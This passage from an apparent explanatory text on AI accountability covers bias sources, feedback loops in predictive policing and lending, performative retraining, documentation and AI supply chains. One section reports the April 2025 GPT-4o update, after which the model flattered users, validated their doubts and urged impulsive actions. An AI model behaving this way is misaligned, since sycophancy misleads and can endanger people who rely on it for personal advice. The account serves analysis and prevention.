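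| Aggregation bias | One model serves groups that need different treatment | General language tools misread tweets by gang-involved young people in Chicago, who were sometimes quoting a local rapper | Letting the model treat groups differently |
| Learning bias | The training method sacrifices some cases for others | Making a model more compact can cost most accuracy on rare cases | Changing the training objective |
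| Evaluation bias | The test data do not resemble the people the system will serve | Dark-skinned women made up 7.4% and 4.4% of two common face benchmarks | Better test data, and results for each group |
| Deployment bias | People use the system for something other than its purpose | Courts use scores that predict reoffending to help decide the length of a sentence | Helping users weigh a prediction against other information |

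Model-centred tests that break results down by group can reveal several of these, including the shortage of Indian photos in ImageNet, if the test set has enough such photos. Measurement bias is much harder to catch this way because the test data usually contain the same bias. The CV model would do well on such a test because its scores would match the assessors' ratings of new applicants. The American hospital model that used past costs to represent illness had the same kind of fault. To find it, someone has to ask where the ratings or the costs came from. Finding deployment bias requires a visit to the court or the ward, since it lies in what people do with the output.

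The seven sources overlap. Suresh and Guttag offer no checklist of remedies, because they don't want to suggest that a complete set exists, and they don't estimate how often each source occurs. Their scheme runs from data collection to deployment, so it leaves out the decision to build a system and any effects that remain after the system is withdrawn. But they draw the process as a circle, because decisions people make with a model's help change the world that the next set of data will come from.

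### A feedback loop in policing

A system is dynamic when its state at one step helps determine its state at the next. For an AI system, the state includes the records, the model trained on them, and the habits of the people who use it. For example, an employer learns how well applicants perform only if it hires them. If it uses a model to choose whom to hire, those choices also determine which records will be available to train the next model.

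In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017), Ensign, Friedler and colleagues worked out the consequences for software that directs police patrols. Their simplest model has one officer and two districts. Each day the officer visits one district, chosen at random with probability proportional to its recorded crimes. If the officer finds a crime, that district's record grows by one. Nobody records crime in the other district that day. The model assumes that the officer finds crime at its true rate, that this rate never changes, that patrols don't deter crime, and that the police want to divide patrols in proportion to crime.

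Suppose the records start at 60 crimes in the first district and 40 in the second, and a patrol in either has a 10 per cent chance of finding a crime. If the odds of patrolling each district stayed the same for 1,000 days, the officer would spend about 600 days in the first district and find about 60 crimes, and about 400 days in the second and find about 40. The records would then be about 120 and 80, which is still 60 to 40. The first district's expected share of recorded crime stays at 60 per cent indefinitely, although the two districts are identical.

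The share stays at 60 per cent only on average. In any single run, chance moves it around until it settles, usually between 50 and 70 per cent from this start. If the records had started at 6 and 4, the usual range would be about 30 to 86 per cent. A few lucky or unlucky early patrols can therefore fix the pattern permanently.

A conventional test would not reveal the problem, because the software predicts that 60 per cent of recorded crimes will come from the first district, and on average 60 per cent of them do.

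Now suppose the true rates are 11 per cent in the first district and 10 per cent in the second. From the same starting point, 600 patrols would find 66 crimes and 400 would find 40, so about 62 per cent of the new records would come from the first district. This raises its share of all records, which brings it more patrols, and its share rises again. Ensign and colleagues prove that all patrols eventually go to the first district, whichever district had more records at the start, although it should get only about 52 per cent if patrols were allocated in proportion to crime.

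This drift can be very slow. With rates this close, the formulas imply that the first district's share would not reach even 70 per cent until the police had added roughly 11,000 records. The drift is faster when the rates differ more and old records expire. Ensign and colleagues simulated two Oakland districts with an estimated 3.69 and 2.82 drug incidents a day, giving each record a 1 per cent chance of disappearing every round. Within 1,000 simulated days, patrols converged on the busier district alone, although its share of the crime justified only 56.7 per cent of them.

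#### Correcting the records

The remedy is to divide each new record by the chance of a patrol in that district that day, so that a crime counts for less when the police were more likely to be there to find it. At the 60 to 40 starting point, a crime in the first district counts as 1 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.67, and a crime in the second as 1 ÷ 0.4, or 2.5. The first district then adds 0.6 × 0.11 × 1.67 = 0.11 to the records on an average day, and the second adds 0.4 × 0.10 × 2.5 = 0.10. The chance of a patrol cancels out, so the first district's share moves towards the correct figure of 0.11 ÷ 0.21, or about 52 per cent. Ensign and colleagues use an equivalent method that randomly discards more of the records from heavily patrolled districts.

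Crimes that residents report also help, because they enter the records wherever the officer is. If reports and patrol discoveries have equal weight in the example above, the first district's share settles at about 54 per cent without any correction. That is close to the right answer, so the danger is greatest for offences that residents seldom report. But this calculation assumes that residents report crime at its true rate in both districts, which Ensign and colleagues regard as a strong assumption.

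They also tested the correction on the algorithm behind PredPol, a commercial product that several American police forces were using. Across 300 simulated years, the uncorrected predictions fluctuated wildly and did not converge on the true ratio, while the corrected ones fluctuated around it. These results show how the algorithm responds to its own records, but they come from simulations rather than patrols in a real city. The correction adjusts only for how often police visit each district, so it could also fail if they record offences in one district that they would overlook in the other.

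Here a technical remedy works well on a sociotechnical problem. Ensign and colleagues had to change only the records that went into the software, but they had to look beyond the software to see that patrols were producing those records. Whether police should go wherever crime is highest remains a question of policy.

### When retraining settles down

Developers usually respond to changing data by retraining. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (*Performative Prediction*, 2020) asked when retraining would end if the model itself was changing the data. They call a prediction *performative* when acting on it influences the outcome. For example, a bank that considers a customer risky may charge a higher interest rate, which makes the customer more likely to default.

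In their notation, θ (theta) stands for the model's parameters, the numbers set during training. D(θ) is the distribution of data, or mix of cases and outcomes, that the developer would observe when people act on that model. Ordinary machine learning assumes a single distribution D, whichever model is in use. A loss function ℓ(z; θ) gives the penalty for the model's error on a case z. Retraining means choosing the next θ to minimize the average loss on data from the current model's D(θ). A model is *stable* if retraining on the data it produces gives the same model.

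Whether retraining reaches a stable model depends on three quantities:

- ε (epsilon), the *sensitivity*, is a limit on how far the data can shift for each unit of change in the model. Perdomo and colleagues measure the shift by how much probability one would have to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other.
- β (beta), the *smoothness*, is a limit on how quickly the slope of the loss can change as the data or the parameters change.
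- γ (gamma), the *strong convexity*, is the least amount by which the loss must curve upwards around its lowest point. A large γ means that one model is clearly best for any given data.

If two versions of a model are some distance apart, the data they produce differ by at most ε times that distance, which changes the slope of the loss by at most εβ times the distance. Because of the loss's curvature, the two retrained models are then at most εβ/γ times the original distance apart. If ε is smaller than γ/β, this factor is below one, so each round of retraining brings the models closer together and they converge on a single stable point.

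Perdomo and colleagues give an example about a biased coin that applies equally well to loans. Suppose a lender has two groups of customers. If it predicted a 50 per cent chance of repayment for everyone, 70 per cent of one group and 30 per cent of the other would repay. But predictions affect repayment, because customers with higher predictions get better terms. For every 10 points a prediction is above or below 50 per cent, the true repayment rate rises or falls by 2 points.

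The lender trains a model on the original records, and it predicts repayment rates of 70 and 30 per cent for the two groups. Repayment then moves to 74 and 26 per cent. The lender retrains the model, which now predicts those figures, and repayment moves to 74.8 and 25.2 per cent. Each change is a fifth of the one before, and the rates settle at 75 and 25 per cent. The model is now stable, and on average its predictions for each group are exactly right, but its use has widened the gap between the groups from 40 points to 50.

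A stable point therefore does not guarantee that the model is fair or harmless, or even that its error is as low as possible. In this example, the lender could reduce its average squared error slightly, from about 0.188 to 0.183, by predicting 83 and 17 per cent. Repayment would move to about 77 and 23 per cent, and outcomes nearer the extremes are easier to predict. The model with the smallest error would therefore push the groups' repayment rates further apart than the stable one does.

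Perdomo and colleagues show that the stable and the most accurate models are close together under certain conditions, but this guarantee can be weak when the loss is very sensitive to changes in the data. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives a mathematical example in which retraining converges on a unique stable model that has the highest loss of all. This happens when ε is between γ/2β and γ/β, values for which convergence is certain.

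Retraining may also never settle on a stable model. Suppose a traffic app predicts a jam, so drivers avoid the road and it stays clear. The developer retrains the app, which then predicts a clear road, so drivers return and cause a jam. Perdomo and colleagues give a simple mathematical example of this pattern, in which the model alternates between two answers forever.

The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) emphasises that the guarantee fails if any one of its conditions is missing. This is a serious restriction, because neural networks generally do not have strongly convex losses. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) describes a later result by Farina and Perdomo that relaxes the limit on sensitivity and holds however the data respond to the model. The developer keeps updating the model with a suitable learning method, then chooses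 at random among all the versions so far. The resulting mixture is nearly stable. But two identical applicants could then receive different decisions depending on which version the developer drew, and this would be hard to justify to either of them.

### Fair decisions with delayed effects

A decision can also satisfy a fairness test when it is made and later harm the people the test is meant to protect. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) studied this in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, using 301,536 American credit scores from 2003 to compare Black and white borrowers. In their simulation, a borrower's score rises by 75 points if they repay a loan and falls by 150 if they default.

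With these numbers, a loan raises someone's expected score only if the chance of repayment is above two thirds. Of 100 borrowers with a 60 per cent chance, 60 would gain 75 points and 40 would lose 150, an average loss of 15. A bank that loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan can expect a profit only if the chance of repayment is above 80 per cent. If it lends only where it expects a profit, it refuses some people whom a loan would probably help, but it does not lower either group's average score.

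Liu and colleagues then required the bank to lend to the same proportion of each group. To comply at the least cost, the bank lent to many Black borrowers who were unlikely to repay, and the group's average score fell. A rule that equalised lending rates only among people who would repay did not have this effect. When a default cost the bank ten times its profit on a good loan, neither rule lowered the average, because the bank lent so cautiously that even equal rates did not require many risky loans.

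The simulation shows that the same rule can help or harm depending on the bank's ratio of loss to profit, which the fairness test does not include. It does not show that equal lending rates are generally harmful. Liu and colleagues treat a refusal as having no effect on the applicant, but someone who needs a car to keep a job may lose a lot when a bank refuses a loan. They also follow people for only one round of lending and use a credit score to represent their welfare. They find that equal rates are more likely to help if the bank has been underestimating the disadvantaged group.

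They instead prefer the lending policy that most improves the disadvantaged group's scores within a limit on the bank's lost profit. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) develops a related idea for training classifiers, in which the developer looks for the most accurate model whose later effects on people stay within stated limits. Both methods need good information about what happened to people after earlier decisions, which many organisations never collect.

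### Feedback, drift and updates

A system can also get worse for reasons other than feedback. *Drift* is a change in the world, or in how people use the system, that the model did not cause. Suresh and Guttag note that data that represented Boston 30 years ago probably would not represent it today. Perdomo and colleagues exclude drift from their theory by assuming that the same model would produce the same data whenever somebody used it. A recession would make that assumption false for a lender. In a *provider update*, the company that supplies the model changes it, so a system that customers tested last month may now respond differently.

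An organisation can often tell these causes apart. It can regularly ask the system a fixed set of questions, repeating each one several times because answers vary by chance. If the pattern of answers changes, the provider has probably changed something. If the answers stay the same but errors in use increase, the world or the users have changed. The organisation can then look at similar places that do not use the system. A change that also appears there is probably drift, while one that appears only where the system is in use suggests feedback.

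Whether a harm came from an update, drift or feedback affects who should have to explain it. A provider can explain an update, and the organisation using a system can explain why it did not check for drift. Whoever decided to train the system on its own results is the natural person to ask about feedback.

#### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and the model became sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually detailed account. The company finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

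The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes that, together, the changes weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy. It calls this an early assessment, so the exact cause remains uncertain.

The usual tests had mostly looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but the tests required before release did not include a specific one for sycophancy. OpenAI released the model because of the positive results, despite the testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision.

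This was a provider update, since ChatGPT's behaviour changed when OpenAI replaced the model. It was also partly a feedback loop, because users' reactions to earlier answers had helped train the new version, and people sometimes reward agreement. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. There was also some drift in how people used ChatGPT. OpenAI observed that people were asking it for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, which made flattery more dangerous.

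A better model-centred test could have caught this problem, and OpenAI promised to add one for sycophancy. It also began allowing concerns about a model's behaviour to block a release even when the measurements look good. The second change is probably more important, because the next fault may be one that nobody has written a test for.

### Documents that change with the system

OpenAI also admitted that it had said too little about the update in its release notes. Most documents about AI have a similar weakness, because they describe a system at one moment. A *model card*, for example, is a short report on how well a model performs, often with separate results for different groups. Mehta, Rogers and Gilbert (2023), in *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems*, consider model cards for BlenderBot 3, a Meta chatbot that combined several models with safety filters and user feedback. A card for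 each component would not explain how the whole chatbot behaved, because the components depended on one another and on what users did.

Impact assessments have nearly the opposite problem. Mehta and colleagues examined one from the Canadian government's process, for a tool that reads employee reviews. It was mostly yes-or-no questions, with little about why the tool might go wrong. China requires companies to file descriptions of their algorithms, but two scholars who read part of the filing for Weibo's "hot search" list concluded that an outsider could have guessed its contents.

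Environmental law is an older cautionary example. Since 1970, American agencies have had to assess the environmental effects of major projects, and the early rules required them to answer every public comment. This opened their decisions to outsiders. But agencies assessed effects piecemeal, and their impact statements often served to justify projects instead of holding anyone accountable. The number of comments has also grown enormously, and one project received about 59,000 in 2020.

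Mehta and colleagues argue for *dynamic documentation*, which developers revise as the system and its effects change. Their main example is the *Reward Report*, named after the numerical reward that a system is trained to increase in reinforcement learning. In it, developers state what they are trying to optimise, how it might fail, which outside bodies they will answer to, and how they use feedback. They also keep a changelog and compare what they expected with what happened.

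A useful changelog entry for the GPT-4o update would have recorded the new signal from the thumbs buttons, flattery as a possible side effect, and the results that would make OpenAI reverse the change. A changelog can also make a technical remedy possible. For example, a police force can divide each crime record by the chance of a patrol only if someone recorded that chance at the time.

The case for Reward Reports is still mostly theoretical. Mehta and colleagues base their argument on the faults of older documents and do not test whether developers who keep a Reward Report notice problems sooner. They also concede that the format does not track a system's performance over time, and suggest adding regular scores from standard tests such as HELM, which rates language models on seven measures including accuracy, bias and toxicity. That would help with known problems, but OpenAI already had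 plenty of good test scores.

OpenAI has taken a partial step in the same direction by promising to announce even subtle updates to ChatGPT and explain the known limitations of each. Such notes would let customers know when to test again. But OpenAI still decides what to put in them, and they still need a forum, such as a regulator enforcing a legal duty to monitor systems after release.

### Beliefs about the right time to act

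Even with good records, people have to decide when to intervene, and their beliefs about timing can rule out a remedy before anyone tries it. In *Unblackboxing How Sociotemporalities Inform AI Accountability*, Hardcastle, Henne and colleagues (2025) studied this in targeted advertising, where companies use machine learning to infer people's interests and auction the chance to show them an advert. They use "sociotemporalities" to mean both the stories people tell about time, such as how fast technology moves, and fixed points such as legal deadlines.

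Some of the researchers had earlier designed TATE, a prototype for recording which companies and processing steps lay behind a particular advert. Between 2016 and 2018, they showed it to 24 people with detailed knowledge of the business in Europe, the United States and Australia. These people worked in advertising technology, publishing, public policy, campaigning organisations and research. In 2024, Hardcastle and colleagues returned to the interviews to examine what the interviewees had said about time.

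Many informants believed that technology moves too fast for regulators. One, who worked in public policy, warned against proposing a framework that would be "already obsolete by the time you get to the regulator". Others thought it was too early to act because the market was immature. Another policy informant expected a few large, competent firms to replace the "dodgy little companies", after which regulation might be more suitable. Together, these beliefs leave hardly any good time to intervene. Waiting for a few large firms to take over would also allow market concentration, one of the problems that informants wanted regulators to address.

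The third constraint was the deadline for complying with the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, which took effect in May 2018. Publishers were busy preparing for it. One informant at a publisher said a whole team was working on compliance and the firm would welcome something like TATE afterwards. Others feared that big companies would respond to any new transparency rule with token gestures, while small ones would struggle to pay for compliance.

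Most informants thought transparency practical only if a company could make money from it. Hardcastle and colleagues compared this and other judgements with what happened later. Informants had thought it practical for users to declare their interests to advertisers, but the idea did not catch on. They had also thought it practical to pay users small sums for clicking on adverts, which has had little uptake. Informants had dismissed web standards that let users signal that they do not want to be tracked. The standard of the time, Do Not Track, failed, but a successor called Global Privacy Control is becoming more widely used and may be enforceable under Californian law. Informants had favoured subscriptions and direct relationships with customers, and both grew.

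The informants were therefore poor judges of what would prove practical, though this conclusion rests on only a handful of predictions. It is also hard to say how much their beliefs about time mattered. One informant from the advertising industry said that established firms profit from the lack of transparency, and such firms would have resisted transparency whatever the pace of change. The complaint about slow regulators may also have been true. Hardcastle and colleagues study it as a belief and do not measure how quickly the technology or the rules were changing.

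The 24 informants also do not represent the industry, because the researchers chose them deliberately and found more through referrals. The original interviews were about possible uses for TATE, and comments about time came up along the way. Hardcastle and colleagues suggest that a different timetable for enforcing the GDPR might have left small companies more room to try transparency. That is plausible, given what the publishers said, but nobody has compared firms that faced different deadlines.

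## Following a system through the organisations that build and run it

Different organisations often handle different stages of a system's life, so tracing a harm back in time usually means tracing it from one company to another. *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an app that transcribes and summarises doctors' appointments. One company trains a general language model. Another adapts it for medicine, using records from two unrelated hospitals. If a summary leaves out a patient's allergy, the fault could lie in the original model, the adaptation, either hospital's records, or a clinic's failure to check the summary.

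Together these organisations form an *AI supply chain*, which also includes whoever provides the computing, software and other services.

### Drawing the map

An investigator can start where the harm happened and work *upstream*, towards the suppliers. For each part of the system, they ask who supplied it, draw an arrow from the supplier to the customer, and then ask who supplied that supplier. It also helps to note what each organisation can change and what it cannot see, because an organisation can only explain what it knows and correct what it controls. The table applies this method to the medical app, with some likely suppliers added.

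| Part of the chain | What the organisation can change | What it usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Data (hospitals, labelling firms) | What staff record and how they label it | Which products end up using the data |
| Computing (chip makers, cloud companies) | Price, capacity and who gets access | What the app tells a doctor about a patient |
| Model (language model developer) | Training, built-in safety limits, updates | The clinics, and what they rely on the model for |
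| Adaptation (app developer) | Further training, instructions to the model, filters | How the original developer trained and tested the model |
| Interface (app developer or medical records firm) | What the doctor sees and how easily the doctor can correct it | Why the model wrote what it did |
| Use (clinic) | Who checks the summaries and what happens after an error | Almost everything that happened before the app arrived |

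The arrows can also form loops. If the app developer trains the next version on doctors' corrections, the clinic is a supplier as well as a customer.

Earlier choices limit what companies further down the chain can change. Hopkins and colleagues consider a developer that adapts a model someone else trained to satisfy a particular definition of fairness. They prove, in a simplified setting, that the developer can undo this constraint, but only by giving up some accuracy or some of its own fairness goal.

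### The accountability horizon

*Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) uses the term *accountability horizon* for the limit of what an organisation can see of its supply chain. An organisation generally knows its direct partners and perhaps their partners, but often nobody beyond that. For example, some universities have bought exam-supervision software that repackages Amazon's facial recognition service. If the service is worse at recognising some groups of people, the exam software will be too. A student whom the software wrongly flags will complain to the university, but the university may know only the software firm, and Amazon may not know which universities use its service.

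An organisation can know who its supplier is without knowing what the supplier did. A model's provider does not know how each customer uses the model, and the customer does not know how it was trained. A risk assessment needs both kinds of information, so Cobbe and colleagues conclude that in many cases no organisation can reliably assess the risks, and that risk management is arguably the wrong way to govern such systems. This conclusion seems too strong. A clinic that cannot see the training data can still check a month of summaries against recordings, and even this partial assessment may catch the missing allergies.

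Their point about power is harder to answer. A large provider has so many customers that it depends little on any one of them, while each customer may depend heavily on the provider. Small customers typically get standard terms that let the provider change or withdraw the service, and they lack the bargaining power to insist on an explanation.

Information also gets less accurate as companies pass it along, as Hopkins and colleagues show for a hiring tool that relies on other firms' software. A common way to explain such a tool's rating is to estimate how much it would change if one fact about the applicant changed slightly. Suppose another year of experience adds 2 points to a CV score from an outside firm, and each of those points adds 3 to the final rating. The extra year then adds 2 × 3 = 6. But the employer has to rely on the outside firm's estimate of the first number, because testing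 that firm's model properly could take thousands of paid queries. If both estimates are 10 per cent too high, the employer will report 2.2 × 3.3 = 7.26, which is 21 per cent too high. If five such estimates were multiplied together, the result would be 61 per cent too high.

Real errors go in both directions, but Hopkins and colleagues prove that random errors can also compound exponentially with the length of the chain. In their simulations with small neural networks, explanations pieced together along the chain differed from those made with access to the whole system, and the gap grew as the chain got longer. An applicant who followed the pieced-together advice would have had to change more to get a different decision. The data were artificial, so the size of the error in real hiring is unknown.

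### Why engineers thought it was somebody else's job

Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, found that engineers who can see only their neighbours in the chain often don't ask those neighbours more questions, even though they could. The researchers interviewed 27 people who build AI, in North America, Asia, Europe and Africa. The interviewees worked at eight companies, from start-ups to multinationals, at three universities, and on six open-source projects, whose code anyone may use and alter. They consistently acknowledged that AI could do harm, but nearly always thought someone elsewhere should deal with it.

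An academic near the top of the chain had devised a general method for making models more accurate. He saw "nothing that would concern me" beyond the ways people can abuse any machine learning. Another interviewee compared himself to someone who makes pipe-making equipment, which a customer uses to make gun barrels. An engineer in the middle of the chain had assembled a machine-translation demonstration from existing parts. He did not take full responsibility for the parts, because others had built them, and he expected whoever deployed the finished service to deal with any bias.

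A technical lead who built virtual-reality software for defence clients was glad that programme managers dealt with the customers, and thought he should not be involved in those conversations at all. By the logic above, people at the bottom of the chain, like him, should have felt responsible.

Widder and Nafus attribute much of this to *modularity*, the practice of building software from self-contained parts. Modularity relies on abstraction and divides people as well as code. One interviewee spent no time on responsible AI because nobody above him had asked him to. Another had to fill in an ethics questionnaire but felt he had no authority to answer questions about the wider product. A third knew all his clients and was confident that none did anything harmful, but he expected to lose track once he had 10,000. Several teams gave the ethics paperwork to contractors.

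Because of the accountability horizon, these engineers were partly right about how little they could see, but some of them had more influence than they tended to assume. One team removed tools that would have made it easy to turn face detection, which finds a face in a picture, into face recognition, which identifies whose it is. Other people could still build the recognition software themselves, but it would take more work. A client in the garment industry asked another team for "object tracking". When an engineer watched the client's videos, she saw people working from six in the morning until nine at night, and realised that the software would report their breaks as time spent doing nothing. Her team kept putting the project off until the client gave up.

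Widder and Nafus propose *located accountability*, an idea they take from Lucy Suchman. It starts from what people know in their own position, whom they deal with, and what they make easier or harder for others to do. Many ethics checklists instead ask an engineer to foresee every use of a system, which would require a view of the whole chain. The translation engineer could not have listed every future use of his demonstration, but he could have tested it for bias, told the next company what he found, and asked to hear about problems that turned up later. A model card would then be a shared document to which each company adds what it learns.

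A more radical option is to give up modularity and build software with the people who will use it, though few companies would pay for the time this can take. Widder and Nafus describe a project in North Carolina whose organisers met community health workers weekly for 19 months, then roughly every other week for six more, to produce a patient intake form.

Twenty-seven interviews cannot show how common these attitudes are. All but one of the interviewees were men, and the study came out just before ChatGPT. Still, companies can take the same view as their engineers. In a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Widder compares OpenAI's response to criticism over its Kenyan data labellers with Nike's early response to criticism over the sweatshops that made its shoes. Both companies pointed out that a subcontractor had hired the workers.

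### A map of 9,700 organisations

An engineer who wants to know who else is in the supply chain has had few places to look. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) built a public map of it in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*. They started with 36 model providers, including OpenAI, Alibaba and Mistral, and searched Google for reports of each provider's deals and partnerships in every month from November 2022 to October 2026. They then used a language model to extract who supplied, funded, owned or regulated whom from more than 13,000 documents, mainly news articles, press releases and company blogs.

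The full map contains about 9,700 organisations. After Cen and colleagues removed unclear relationships and rarely mentioned organisations, 4,520 organisations and 37,472 links remained. To check the language model's work, they compared 50 randomly chosen relationships with the original documents. They confirmed every detail of 45, could not check four, and found one mistake, where the model had recorded a deal as proposed when it was already in place. The result is good, but the check does not show how many relationships the map has missed.

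The map shows some surprising chains. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, had access to OpenAI's models through a licence from Microsoft. Scale AI prepared training data for Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta, and in 2025 Meta bought 49 per cent of it, which made Meta part-owner of a supplier to its rival Google. The map also indicates how far a fault might spread. Google, Amazon and the chip maker NVIDIA each had more than 1,000 organisations within two steps downstream, counting only the supply of goods and services.

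Cen and colleagues also measured how concentrated the links between companies are.

| Links between companies | Number of companies | Share held by the best-connected 10% | Effective number of companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3,677 | 80% | 51 |
| Computing and hardware | 740 | 86% | 18 |
| Models | 1,204 | 85% | 28 |
| Data | 559 | 71% | 38 |

The last column is 1 divided by the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a standard measure of concentration calculated by squaring each company's share of the links and adding up the results. If four companies each had a quarter of the links, the index would be 4 × 1/16, or 1/4, and the column would show 4. Links in computing and hardware are about as concentrated among the 740 companies there as they would be among 18 companies with equal shares.

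These figures count reported relationships, not money. A relationship counts again in each month that somebody reports it, which gives famous firms more weight. Microsoft and OpenAI, for example, have a link in all 48 months. About 80 per cent of the monthly links are based on a single document, and private deals are missing. Because the search began with model providers and was conducted in English, it probably also misses many of the smaller firms that label data.

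Cen and colleagues conclude that concentration is rising, mainly because the share of links held by the best-connected tenth of companies has tended to grow. The evidence for this is weaker, because the effective number of companies has also grown, which normally indicates less concentration. Both measures can rise just because small companies join. For example, if ten companies have ten links each, the top tenth is one company, with 10 per cent of the links. If 90 companies with one link each then join, the top tenth becomes the original ten, which now hold 53 per cent of the links without having gained any, and the effective number of companies rises from 10 to 33.

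The map is most useful to an investigator as a list of whom to ask. It can show that Scale AI supplied data to Google, but not whether a particular batch of labels caused a particular error.

### Cascades

Each component of an AI system changes the information the next one receives, and these changes can strengthen, weaken or cancel one another. Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, call this process a *cascade*. Even a complete map of suppliers would not show it. Auditors can study the *component cascade*, which is how the parts affect one another, and the *stakeholder cascade*, which is who controls each part and how much of the rest they can see.

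Neumann and Singh list five kinds of change, or "transformation", that a component can make:

- *Augmentative* transformations add information or abilities, such as a search through a company's documents.
- *Behavioural* transformations alter how the model processes information, for example through standing instructions or further training.
- *End-user contextual* transformations bring in information about the person, such as past conversations.
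- *Restrictive* transformations remove or block something, as a safety filter does.
- *Presentational* transformations change the format of the answer.

They illustrate the cascade with a mental health chatbot that a company provides for its staff:

1. An employee writes, "I'm feeling overwhelmed."
2. A private database adds the employee's recent messages about project deadlines and working late.
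3. An outside firm's AI service assesses whether this is a mental health crisis, and returns a yes.
4. That result sends a crisis plan to the company's server.
5. The server passes the plan and the background to an open-weight language model, which writes a therapeutic reply suited to a crisis.
6. The employee receives the reply, and the company now has a formal report of a high-priority case.

The employee may only have been having a bad afternoon. Yet every component could have worked as its makers intended, since the messages were relevant, the service was built to be cautious, and the language model followed the plan. A tester who sent the employee's sentence straight to the language model would probably get a mild and sensible reply. Someone who tested the whole chatbot would see the overreaction, but might not be able to tell whether the database or the crisis service had caused it.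 They could investigate by sending the message again with the database switched off, much as Anthropic's investigators replayed their incidents. But Anthropic controlled the models it was replaying, and this test would require several organisations to cooperate.

Neumann and Singh made up this example to illustrate a conceptual argument. They did not measure how often cascades cause harm or how serious that harm is.

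### The arithmetic of parts and wholes

Small failure rates add up quickly. Suppose a chatbot has five parts from different suppliers, each part works 98 per cent of the time, and the chatbot gives a good answer only when all five work. If the failures are independent, so that a failure in one part doesn't change the chance of failure in the others, the chance that all five work is 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98, or about 90 per cent. Each supplier can truthfully report a failure rate of 2 per cent while almost one user in ten gets a bad answer. With ten such parts, the chance that all of them work falls to about 82 per cent.

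In practice, failures are often related. All five parts might fail on the same messages, perhaps those in a dialect that was rare in everybody's training data. The chatbot would then work 98 per cent of the time, but speakers of that dialect would experience nearly all the failures. At the other extreme, if no two parts ever fail on the same message, the chatbot works 90 per cent of the time. That is the lowest possible rate, provided each part still works 98 per cent of the time inside the chatbot.

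But suppliers usually measure their parts outside the chatbot. The crisis service might be right about 98 per cent of single messages but only 80 per cent of messages that arrive with a week of background from the database. The estimate for the whole chatbot, which assumes that the parts err independently, then drops from 90 to 74 per cent, although no supplier has reported a false figure. Cobbe and colleagues have this kind of case in mind when they warn that statistical guarantees may not hold once people combine systems.

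Interactions can also help. If a counsellor reads each flagged message before anyone files a report, they will catch some of the service's mistakes, and the chatbot will do better than the multiplication suggests.

### Whether contracts, standards and open weights are enough

Other industries manage long supply chains without anyone seeing the whole chain. A car maker relies on specifications, certificates and contracts rather than watching its suppliers' suppliers make bolts. AI companies could plausibly do the same. Customers could demand information in their contracts, companies could pass it along the chain in standard formats, and developers could publish their models' weights so that anyone can inspect them.

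Contracts do help. Widder and Nafus suggest that customers should routinely ask whether people consented to the use of their data and whether labellers received a fair wage, as buyers of physical goods often do. Model providers could also check who their customers are and what they intend, as banks must. But each check reaches only a step or two along the chain, and a customer needs enough bargaining power to get an answer. Gansky, a researcher at Arizona State University, read three years of emails between public planners in Oregon and the company that sold them an AI tool. The planners insisted on transparency but ran into trade secrecy and non-disclosure agreements. This is a single case, but even a persistent public body met these obstacles. Non-disclosure agreements are themselves contracts, so contracts can hide information as well as reveal it.

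Standard formats such as SPDX and CycloneDX can already list the data and models behind a product, but *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) points out that nothing fills in the list automatically. The study followed 232,270 chains from datasets to models to applications, and looked at the licences that set out how people may use each one. In 91,067 chains, or 39 per cent, something with an unknown licence upstream had led to something with a definite licence downstream, which in effect hid the uncertainty. A licence is one of the easier facts to record, so information about labellers' working conditions or gaps in the data is unlikely to have been passed on more reliably.

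Poor records also worsen the problem of many hands. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes the result as a "nobody's fault" environment, in which each company can plausibly blame another.

Open weights offer more, because an auditor can run and examine the model without asking permission. Researchers can also sometimes recover missing records. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) presents a method for working out which models a given model descends from, using its configuration files and the tags on its web page. Such methods could be valuable on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models that now hosts more than two million of them, according to *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026). But in the workplace chatbot, the language model was already the open part. The overreaction began with the database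 and the crisis service, and an auditor could learn nothing about either from the model's weights.

Some risks are also impossible for a supplier to disclose. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why the final user may not know about a risk from further up the supply chain: a supplier is keeping it confidential, the supplier is unaware of it, or it arises only when different companies' technologies interact. A contract can deal with confidentiality, but it cannot make a supplier disclose a risk that does not exist until someone else combines the parts. Someone has to run the assembled system to find that kind of risk.

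AI agents choose their own steps and tools, which makes the chain even harder to document in advance. An agent may find an outside service and start using it in the middle of a task, so nobody could have named that service in a contract or an ingredients list. But the organisation running the agent can log every service the agent called and the data they exchanged, which would let an investigator reconstruct at least that part of the chain afterwards.

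## Checking what changes from one place to another

The organisations in a supply chain are usually in different places, and so are the people affected by the system. An investigator therefore has to check whether a system that works in one hospital or country also works in the next one that buys it. Assuming that it does is called the portability trap. The investigator also has to find out who bears the burdens of making and running the system, because those people may live far from its users.

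### The same detector in two populations

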